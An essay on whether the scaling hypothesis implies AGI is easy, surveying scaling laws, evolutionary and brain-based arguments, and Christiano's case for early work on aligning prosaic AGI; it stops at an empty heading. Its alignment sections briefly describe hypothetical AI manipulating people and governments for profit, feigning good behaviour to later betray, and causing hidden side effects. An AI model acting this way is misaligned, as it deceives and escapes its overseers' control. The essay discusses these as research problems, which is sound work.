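# Does the Scaling Hypothesis Mean That AGI Is Easy? Consequences for Timelines and Alignment

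## The argument from scaling to easy AGI, and three things "easy" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple learning methods will produce general intelligence if given enough computation and data. Some people who accept the hypothesis infer that AGI is an easy problem, and from this they draw conclusions about when it will arrive and how much research is needed to make it safe.

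Definitions of AGI use different criteria. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition as a system that would match or exceed humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A 1997 definition, from work on international security, required systems to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes a six-level scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, which grades systems by what they can do and ignores how they do it. A definition based on performance is more useful for asking whether AGI is easy, because it does not assume what kind of machine AGI has to be.

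Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each error. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

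Loss measures how badly a model predicts. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of one half, its loss on that word is one bit, and at a probability of one eighth the loss is three bits. Researchers average this over text that the model never saw in training. This average is also called log-perplexity. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

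### The inference, premise by premise

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), describes a "popular thesis that intelligence is easy", on which intelligence comes from choosing the right learning and search algorithms and then adding more data and parameters. Some supporters put it more bluntly and leave out the reasoning. Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, for example, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (quoted in the business magazine Verdict). The full argument runs as follows.

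1. Loss falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow.
2. Lower loss brings more general ability.
3. This continues up to human level, within compute and data that people can reach.
4. So no basic new idea about how intelligence works is missing.

Premise 1 has the most evidence. Loss follows a power law in compute, L = a × C^−k, where a and k are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite early measurements that put k between 0.07 and 0.35 for tasks such as vision, audio and language, and note that engineers rely on such laws to choose a design using small models before they pay for a large one. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen uses the fit L = 2.57 × C^−0.048 for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced that year. With an exponent that small, improvement is predictable but extremely expensive. Ten times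 the compute lowers the loss by only about a tenth, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times the compute.

Loss is still falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But this is a trend over time, while the power law relates loss to compute, so the faster fall could come from more compute or from better methods.

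Premise 2 needs an argument linking prediction to intelligence. The usual one is what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. A model cannot predict unseen text by memorising old text, so it has to find compact regularities, and the most compact account of a body of text may include a working model of the world that produced it. There is some direct evidence for this. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who found that a language model playing Othello represented the board internally and that this representation affected its moves. They take such results to show that models build something like a simulation at least some of the time, which is much less than the hypothesis needs.

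The link between loss and ability is also loose in practice. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to later training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. So ability can rise a lot while loss hardly changes. This is consistent with Premise 2, which is only that lower loss helps. But nobody has a table for converting loss into ability. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the loss axis of OpenAI's graph.

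That gap matters most for premise 3, which is an extrapolation and so needs a target. In 2020 Branwen tried using human performance at predicting text. Patchy human benchmarks suggested that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's. If so, the fitted curve reaches the human error level at roughly 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible and listed ways the whole approach might have failed: the necessary text might not exist, or the models might stop improving at a poor level because abstraction needs a different architecture.

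The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but it could also be true without them. For example, pretraining alone might stop short of human level, and reinforcement learning, a decades-old method, might make up the difference. Premise 3 would then be false for pretraining, but no basic new idea would have been missing. In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022), the blogger porby reached the conclusion more directly, from how much crude architectures could already do: "The problem we thought was hard just isn't." A commenter there, who was also not much surprised by recent progress, thought that between 0 and 20 key breakthroughs most likely remained, where 0 means that scaling is enough. Every model released up to then was compatible with that range.

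### Dates and alignment need premises of their own

None of the four steps includes a date. "AGI is soon" follows from "no idea is missing" only if spending on compute and the efficiency of hardware and methods grow fast enough to reach the required level soon.

Branwen turned the 2.2-million-fold gap into dates in two ways. If the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in the preceding years, it would cover the gap in a little over six years, by 2027. Alternatively, developers could wait for prices to fall. A training run of that size would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, but if the cost of a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, it would fall to about $1 billion in 2038. Both calculations use the same curve and target, so the eleven-year difference comes entirely from assumptions about money and growth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief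 executive, also included spending in his explanation when he predicted in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. He wrote that deep learning worked, that it improved predictably with scale, and that "we dedicated increasing resources to it".

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen discusses a more general version of the argument from growth and credits it to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument is that the inputs to AI are now growing very quickly, so each year covers an unusually large part of the range of possible requirements for AGI and has an unusually high chance of success. Benson-Tilsen accepts this logic only if all the needed inputs are growing. Chips and data centres are, but if AGI also needs deep new thinking about what intelligence is, that input grows slowly,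 because many new researchers work on extending existing ideas and because extra people do little to speed up work that has to happen in sequence. A short timeline based on growth in compute therefore assumes step 4, so it cannot be evidence for it.

Conclusions about alignment need a different additional premise. Suppose step 4 is right and AGI will be a much larger relative of today's language models. One person infers that safety researchers can do most of their work by experimenting on existing models. This requires the further premise that findings about today's models carry over to much more capable ones, which Thane Ruthenis denies in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). Another person infers that alignment will be harder, because the developers will have grown a mind by a process they do not understand. That inference is also invalid without a further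 premise.

People do change their minds about when AGI will arrive without changing their minds about how it will behave. *What if we don't need a hard left turn to reach AGI* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that many forecasters had done this in response to progress in language models, and treated it as a contradiction. It need not be one, since the dates and the behaviour depend on different premises, but the complaint is fair to the extent that those forecasters never said which premise they were keeping.

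### Easy in ideas, easy to find, easy in resources

The word "easy" is also ambiguous. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work* (2023) sets a believer in scaling against a sceptic, and the believer marvels that it is "this easy to make big-blobs-of-compute intelligent". The believer's reasons are that the training task is crude, that most of the data is junk, and that GPT-4 cost about 0.03% of Microsoft's yearly revenue. This combines evidence about how hard the ideas are with evidence about how much money is needed. The two can be completely unrelated, as the history of the atomic bomb shows.

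In March 1939, a few months after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Edward Teller took part in a conference at Princeton on whether an atomic weapon was possible. The principle was already clear, but Niels Bohr objected that nobody could separate the rare form of uranium a bomb required without turning the country into a gigantic factory. Years later, Bohr visited Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. In Teller's account, which Branwen quotes, Teller was about to say "You see", but Bohr spoke first, saying that he had told them it would take the whole country and "You have done just that." The project cost about $2 billion in 1946 dollars.

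The atomic bomb was easy in ideas, since no basic principle was missing, but the resources it needed made it very hard to build. Someone who knew only the physics of 1939 could not have told whether it would take five years or fifty. Bohr understood the physics as well as anyone, but he doubted that a country would pay for it. Branwen mentions the bomb partly to contrast the costs. GPT-3's compute cost perhaps $5 million, several thousand times less than the bomb after adjusting for inflation, so in 2020 there was plenty of room to spend more.

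It is also hard to tell beforehand whether a problem is easy in ideas, because a sufficient set of ideas and an insufficient one can look much the same before a success. Branwen's essay quotes two people speaking after the fact. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be made, and that once this was known, others would need only a few years to make one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled that for large neural networks "the ideas were all there" and that the field lacked data, compute and the conviction that the combination would work.

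Steven Byrnes expects AGI to be the opposite of the bomb, requiring difficult new ideas but few resources. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the dangerous kind of AI will come from a paradigm nobody has yet worked out, and that once researchers have it, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work will take it from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario built on language models, puts the same stage at millions of person-years. On Byrnes's view, AGI would arrive abruptly after a long wait.

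"Easy" can also mean easy to find, whether or not anyone has already thought of the design. This depends on how common working designs are and whether a search that improves step by step will reach one. Richard Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) draws the distinction for training: on "easy paths" many different training environments would push a system towards general intelligence, while on "hard paths" such environments are rare and somebody has to design one carefully. A small piece of evidence suggests that one component of intelligence, learning how to learn, is easy to find. The DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whom Branwen quotes, reported that networks with memory developed this ability when his team trained them by reinforcement on a series of related tasks, whichever architecture the team used: "You can't stop it." Even when designs are easy to find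 in this sense, the search may take a lot of compute, and the people running it may get a working system without a theory of why it works.

| Sense of "easy" | What it would mean for dates | What it would mean for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| In ideas: no basic new idea is missing | No wait of unknown length for a breakthrough. Sets no date, since someone must still build it and pay for it. | Researchers can study early relatives of the eventual system. Does not show that their findings will carry over, or that alignment itself needs no new ideas. |
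| To find: a search will hit on a working design | Several groups could get there separately, so one group's delay may change little. Leaves the cost of the search open. | Developers may have AGI before they understand it. Does not show what goals the designs they find will have. |
| In resources: compute, data, money and labour are within reach | AGI could follow quickly once the ideas exist. Sets no date while an idea is missing. | Many actors could build it, possibly with little warning. Says nothing about how hard the technical problem is. |

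Scaling results bear most directly on the first row, but only through premises 2 and 3. They also give some evidence about the second, because training is itself a search. For the third, they provide estimates of cost, but whether anyone can afford it depends on who is paying and in what year. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued for studying alignment on the assumption that existing methods are enough to build AGI, a scenario he called "prosaic AGI". His argument requires only that AGI be easy in ideas, so it would hold even if AGI cost as much as Bohr's factory.

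### Two meanings of "strong" and "weak"

The labels for the scaling hypothesis itself can also mislead. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis holds that, once somebody has found a scalable architecture, training ever larger networks is enough to produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. The weak scaling hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind in 2020, holds that each part of an intelligent system can be very large and can scale, but that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. Believers in the two hypotheses disagree about whether ideas are still missing.

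Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "weak" and "strong" for different claims. Their weak version says that loss falls as a power law in compute, which is premise 1. Their strong version says that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls, which is premise 2 plus the claim that the abilities are unpredictable. They think no experiment could refute the strong version. Someone could accept both versions and still believe that AGI needs a missing idea, because the new abilities might stop short of human level. Someone could also accept Branwen's strong hypothesis but expect each ability to emerge predictably.

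Readers of the two philosophers would therefore take "the evidence supports only the weak scaling hypothesis" to mean that the loss curves hold and the rest is unproven, while readers of Branwen would take it to mean that scaling will not be enough without new algorithms. From here on, "strong" and "weak" have Branwen's meanings, and "scaling law" refers to the regularity in the loss curves.

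## 1976 to 2015: arguments from brains and evolution that intelligence is not hard to produce

The belief that intelligence is easy to produce is older than the scaling laws. Its early supporters argued from biology that natural selection had made intelligent animals without planning, so engineers with powerful enough computers should be able to do it too. Hans Moravec, later a well-known roboticist, made this case as a graduate student at Stanford in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), pointing out that intelligence had evolved more than once. Humans and octopuses both descend from something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves, yet a Cousteau film showed an octopus pulling the cork from a fishbowl to eat the lobster inside. Most birds beat all mammals except the higher primates at some kinds of learning, using brain regions that mammals lack.

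### Moravec's wait for hardware

Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on computers that were about a million times too weak. He estimated that human vision carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, each on an image of a million points. His laboratory's computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower than human vision. He compared the problem to flight, where an aircraft with a weak engine has to be almost perfectly designed, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can then improve a crude machine by experiment. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the power of a human brain.

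His advisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). McCarthy doubted that current ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that a 1976 computer could reach human level if somebody programmed it well enough. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy called this "simply false" and suggested that Moravec test it by running such a program on the existing computer. By Moravec's figures, a full analysis of one image would take about two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

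McCarthy thought, as Steven Byrnes does today, that the resources for AGI were easy to get but the ideas were hard to find. Moravec thought the opposite. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he later granted that a view like McCarthy's could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, enough to overwhelm any computer built by then.

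Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked out a more careful figure from the retina, nerve tissue whose function scientists understand fairly well. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions a second. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In an earlier version, he scaled by number of neurons instead of volume and got a figure ten times lower.

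His dates moved too, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10^12 | In about ten years, through a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | In about 20 years, as a supercomputer, if people worked as hard on it as on weapons |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
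| 1990s | 10^14 | In the 2020s or about 2030, for $1,000 |

The early dates failed mostly because nobody paid for an Apollo project and prices fell far more slowly than he had expected. His 1976 forecast implied that the power of a small computer would cost about a dollar by 1986, but by his later account, roughly that much power still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. The 1998 hardware forecast has held up much better. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, can perform about 8 × 10^13 operations a second.

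Moravec's prediction covered intelligence as well as hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". In 2012 the world's fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 operations a second, a hundred times his figure for a brain, and nobody had a program for it that could match a person. Moravec had already argued that such machines were too valuable to use for imitating one human, so AI would advance only with the computers its researchers could afford. One piece of his evidence was that programs for reading printed text used hand-built rules when computers ran at 10 million instructions a second, and began to learn from examples once computers passed 100 million. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he gave 2050 as the date by which machines with the computing power of a brain would start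 to rival humans, so he did not expect intelligence to arrive together with cheap hardware.

A bigger problem is that the estimate of 10^14 operations a second covers only running a mind that already exists, not the computation needed to find the program. Evolution found one, but only after searching across a whole planet for hundreds of millions of years.

### Two arguments from evolution

Whether that search tells engineers anything is the subject of a paper by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments that earlier writers had run together. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

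1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a human without extreme difficulty.
4. If engineers can build one without extreme difficulty, they will probably succeed fairly soon.

They accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 depends on how good engineers are compared with evolution, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give some reasons for optimism. People managed fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are all hard for evolution, because people can plan and use theory. On this view, evolution's success sets an upper bound on the difficulty of producing intelligence.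 But anyone confident enough in engineers does not need the argument, since good enough engineers would solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with a claim about computers. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate designs, keeps those that score best on some test, and alters and recombines them to make new candidates. If computers will soon be fast enough to do as much of this as natural selection did, engineers can evolve an intelligent machine without understanding how it works.

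Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast such a computer would have to be. They counted only the work done by nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, because an engineer does not need to evolve metabolism again. There are about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons, which is a generous estimate. Allowing for all other animals raises the total to 10^25. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic electrical one. More detailed models can take 10,000 times as many operations as the electrical one, while models that treat groups of neurons together can take a thousandth as many as the simple one. To fit a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than real time.

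Their result is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS (operations per second), or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations over a year. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the lowest inputs they list multiply to about 10^34, a thousand times the published minimum. This discrepancy does not change their conclusion. The fastest computer in 2012 provided 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, even 10^31 FLOPS was a century away, and 10^44 was nearly two centuries away.

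The true requirement could be far lower. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that were always lethal also kept recurring. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They also left out the computation needed to simulate bodies and an environment, which could raise the requirement. They doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument to work.

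So neither argument shows that AGI would take few resources. The compute estimate is an upper bound on the compute needed by one very wasteful method, and it was so high that it ruled out almost nothing. The evolutionary record might still show that intelligence is easy to find, but that depends on premise 2.

### Why every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Shulman and Bostrom define premise 2 by contrasting two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple, easily discovered algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution needs extraordinary luck and succeeds on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

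However rare intelligence is, all the beings who ask about it live on planets where it evolved, so they could not have observed a failure there. This is an observation selection effect. Philosophers disagree about how to reason under it, so one success out of one observed planet may not favour the first possibility.

Suppose that 1,000 planets have life, and that two hypotheses seem equally likely in advance: intelligence is easy and evolves on 900 of the planets, or it is hard and evolves on one. Suppose also that every civilisation has the same number of members. What should a member of one of these civilisations conclude from the evolution of intelligence on its planet?

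- **The self-sampling assumption** (SSA) is that observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers in some reference class, here all evolved intelligent beings. On either hypothesis, 100% of these beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet. The observation favours neither hypothesis, and the odds stay even.
- **The self-indication assumption** (SIA) adds that the fact of one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. There are 900 times as many if intelligence is easy, so the odds become 900 to 1, and the probability that intelligence is hard falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

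With the paper's numbers, SIA favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. It does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because life would then usually become intelligent early, and few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives a nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must be certain of it.

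People who reject SIA need evidence that does not depend on the existence of observers, and other clever animals provide some. Suppose that clever animals outside the observers' own line of descent appear on 90% of civilised planets if intelligence is easy and on 9% if it is hard. Observers could exist without these animals, so finding them is ordinary evidence. It multiplies the odds in favour of easy intelligence by 10, from even to 10 to 1 under SSA and from 900 to 1 to 9,000 to 1 under SIA.

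### Clever animals and hard steps

Earth has such animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line leading to crows and ravens split from the human line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from the earliest nervous systems to this level of ability is unlikely to be extremely hard.

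The difficulty could still lie elsewhere. A crow's brain might use methods that work well up to a point but cannot be extended to human level, much as a chess program cannot be extended to do science. Nervous systems appear in the record only once, so their origin could have required any amount of luck. The common ancestor might also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many separate lineages, but they all use proteins that the common ancestor already had. No other living species has reached human level, though this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following by driving them extinct, as humans did to many large animals.

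The timing of evolution limits how many improbable steps it can have included. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than Earth's whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps by time t grows roughly as t^n. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, so with n hard steps, only about 0.8^n of the planets that ever produce intelligence would do so this early. This is 21% for n = 7 and about 1% for n = 20, so dozens of hard steps are unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

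The model cannot show how hard the steps were. Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, a lock that would take ten hours on average and one that would take a million years both open after about the same fraction of an hour. So a single early step could still be hard enough to make intelligence as rare as Hard Intelligence requires.

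Researchers still dispute whether there were any hard steps. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there were none, and that humans arrived late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) finds the hard-steps model attractive, partly because it offers a simple explanation for why nobody has seen signs of intelligent life elsewhere. If the environment did determine when humans could evolve, the date of their arrival is little evidence about whether intelligence is hard to produce.

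Under SSA, then, the record supports premise 2 at most moderately, and mostly for the period after nervous systems appeared. That may be enough for engineers, who already have computers and do not have to invent the neuron. But if premise 2 is false, the compute estimate is no longer an upper limit. A search that works on one planet in a billion would need about a billion runs, on average, to succeed once. Most later forecasts that used evolution as an upper limit on the compute for AGI did not account for this.

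### The human brain as a larger primate brain

If there was no hard step between monkeys and humans, the human brain might be an ordinary primate brain that is unusually large. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested this by comparing the number of brain cells across species. Her group broke brain tissue down into a uniform mixture, counted the cells in a sample, and used that count to work out the total. Herculano-Houzel (2009) calculates in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that a typical primate brain of 1.5 kilograms should contain 93 billion neurons. Human brains contain about 86 billion.

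Other kinds of brain do not grow as efficiently as primate brains. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, compared with only 11 times in primates. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh 35 kilograms, about four times as much as a blue whale's brain. This explains why capuchin monkeys, whose brains weigh 52 grams, have more than twice as many neurons as capybaras, whose brains weigh 75 grams.

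These results fit the strong scaling hypothesis well, including its condition that somebody must first find a scalable architecture, which primates had and rodents did not. But nobody knows how lucky primates were to get it. Shulman's list of hard steps that could have occurred early without leaving any visible sign includes a brain architecture that happens to scale well. If that step was hard, the later step from monkeys to humans would look easy because primates already had the architecture.

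Neuron counts also leave out how the neurons are connected. Herculano-Houzel allows that particular arrangements, such as the relative sizes of different areas, contribute to human thinking. The primate rule also fits less well for the cerebral cortex alone, where it predicts 25 billion neurons and humans have 16 billion. However, Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports that her group later found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons during human evolution, which is evidence against an enlarged prefrontal region, a popular candidate for a special human feature.

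Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. If ability depended only on the number of neurons, and each tripling brought a similar gain, humans would be about as far ahead of gorillas as gorillas are ahead of baboons. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may instead rise exponentially with the number of neurons or jump at certain thresholds. In either case, the number of neurons could still explain why humans are further ahead than that, but she had no measurements of ability that could confirm either possibility.

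### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell (2015) argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that copying the brain would require solving only a few separate problems. He proposes that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, and that only the learning and reward systems, a rough initial layout and a small set of simple circuits are innate. He contrasts this with the evolved modularity hypothesis, popular in evolutionary psychology, which holds that most of the mind's machinery is innate and learning mainly adjusts it. On that hypothesis, even a large and regular brain could contain many specialised mechanisms that evolved one at a time, and anyone who wanted to copy it would have many separate problems to solve.

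His main evidence comes from brains that receive unusual inputs. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. This area developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not quite as well as normal. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex.

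Cannell also argues that the genome cannot specify 100 trillion connections between neurons one by one, because it has to describe the whole body. Moravec had made a similar point in 1998, comparing the few billion bits of the human genome with the brain's 100 billion neurons. Evolution can also find a short description, repeated across a large area of cortex, much more easily than a long one.

A commenter on the post defended the idea that the brain has evolved modules. The same regions do the same jobs in different people and even in different species. Damage to one region can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces, which is odd if any other region could learn the task. Many mammals behave in complex ways as soon as they are born. The rewired regions also work less well than the usual ones, which remain and might be doing part of the work.

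Cannell replied that researchers had recorded activity directly in the rewired cortex and knew it was processing vision. He thought regions might specialise in the same way in everyone simply because of where they are, since visual cortex is the part closest to the input from the eyes. He also argued that damage to the area storing a learned skill would destroy it just as surely as damage to the area for an innate one. These are good answers about the senses, but they are weaker for language or planning. Sight and hearing both involve finding patterns in a stream of input, and a region that can switch between them might not be able to learn everything else.

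If Cannell is right, AGI is easy to find in a fairly strong sense, because evolution needed only a compact learning system and experience supplied the rest. AGI would also take fewer ideas, since engineers would have to discover one system instead of hundreds, though a short algorithm can still be hard to think of. Cannell relied on the recent success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, as evidence that researchers already had roughly the right kind of algorithm. In 2015, that evidence came mostly from recognising images and speech and from playing Atari games.

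From this Cannell concluded, much as Moravec had, that AGI could arrive around the time that people could build and train artificial networks with about as much computing power as a brain. At the time, one graphics processor could handle a network with about 10 billion connections, so he thought a large organisation might soon reach that goal. A commenter calculated that a whole brain would need about 15,000 such processors, and asked how many times that number researchers would need for the experiments that failed before one worked. Moravec's estimate has the same gap between the computing power needed to run a mind and the amount needed to find one. Forecasters after 2020 tried to fill this gap with several biological estimates.

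Cannell also drew a conclusion about alignment. If the training data determines what a universal learner becomes, then an AGI that learns from human data may end up with a fairly human mind, and developers can shape it by controlling what it experiences. He proposed raising AI systems in simulated worlds, without letting them know they were simulated, and moving only the safe ones to more realistic settings. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because his own hypothesis treats the reward system as one of the few innate parts of the brain, and a rather complicated one. A machine with the same ability to learn and the same data, but a different reward system, could come to understand people very well without sharing their goals.

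## 2016 to 2019: alignment research if AGI needs no new ideas

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, published an essay on aligning "prosaic AGI". He used the term for a system that can replicate human behaviour even though its builders discovered nothing qualitatively new about how intelligence works. He concluded that researchers could start working on aligning such a system immediately, and that waiting would be dangerous.

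### What building AGI would teach

Christiano argues against the view that alignment research should wait because nobody can make a machine safe before knowing what it will look like.

1. AGI may well be prosaic.
2. Nobody knows how to align a prosaic AGI today.
3. Building one would reveal no new idea about intelligence, and little else that makes alignment easier to approach.
4. So if researchers wait for AGI before they work on alignment, they will have to do nearly all of the work with AGI already in the world.

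To illustrate step 2, Christiano imagined a company run by a reinforcement learning system whose reward is the company's profit. It might make cheaper goods than any human competitor, but it might also manipulate people and influence governments, which can also raise profits. The shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward signal. They would prefer a system that looked after their interests, but nobody knew how to train one, because reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate and nobody can write down human wishes in that form.

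Step 4 is a problem because AGI would be hard to contain while the research went on. Developers could limit their systems enough to keep control of them, but anyone who loosened the limits would gain an economic advantage, and a few such developers might quickly overtake the rest. Christiano thought humanity would probably get through such a period, though with an unreasonably high chance of a very bad outcome.

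Step 3 is the most debatable. Christiano granted that the builders would learn which approach works and how to train large models, and would have a real system to experiment on. He guessed that this might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. But existing alignment proposals depended very little on such details, so he did not expect the details to take anyone from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

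This assumes that experience with a capable system would not supply new ideas about alignment, but it might. In 2019 Christiano named some observations that would change his mind, such as seeing an AI behave well in order to win people's trust and later betray them. His argument therefore supports the claim that research can start early better than the claim that later experience will add little.

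### Code for one problem and proposals for the other

Christiano also pointed out that in 2016 a researcher could already write a program that might become superhuman, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment, but nobody could write a comparable program for alignment. Several alignment proposals seemed appealing, but researchers still needed some good ideas before they would know what experiments to run. Finding those ideas is conceptual work, which means settling what the problem is or what a solution would look like.

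An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2018 critique of Christiano's plans helps explain the asymmetry. If developers want a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, they can run each candidate, count its moves and reward the best. But they may also want the program to do nothing else, and in particular not to use the computer's memory chips to transmit mobile phone signals. No simple score measures the absence of every possible hidden side effect, so a careful team has to solve a new problem before it starts training, while a careless team can start immediately. Yudkowsky thought that difficulties of this sort would very plausibly add two years to the development of a safe system. Christiano hoped to use a more capable AI, with access to the weaker one's internal computations, to look for hidden side effects. He considered this hard but saw no reason yet for great pessimism.

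A program that might become superhuman is only weak evidence that AGI is close. John McCarthy made much the same complaint about Moravec's brute-force solutions 40 years earlier. But Christiano's asymmetry requires only that AI developers knew what to try next and alignment researchers did not.

The asymmetry also described the situation in 2016, and it could change. Christiano later led the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. RLHF gave developers an alignment method they could run, in which people compare a model's outputs and training then rewards the kinds of output they prefer. It evidently left conceptual problems that Christiano thought worth his time, since he said in *AMA*, an online question session, that he left OpenAI mainly to work on such problems.

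### The cost of not knowing the design

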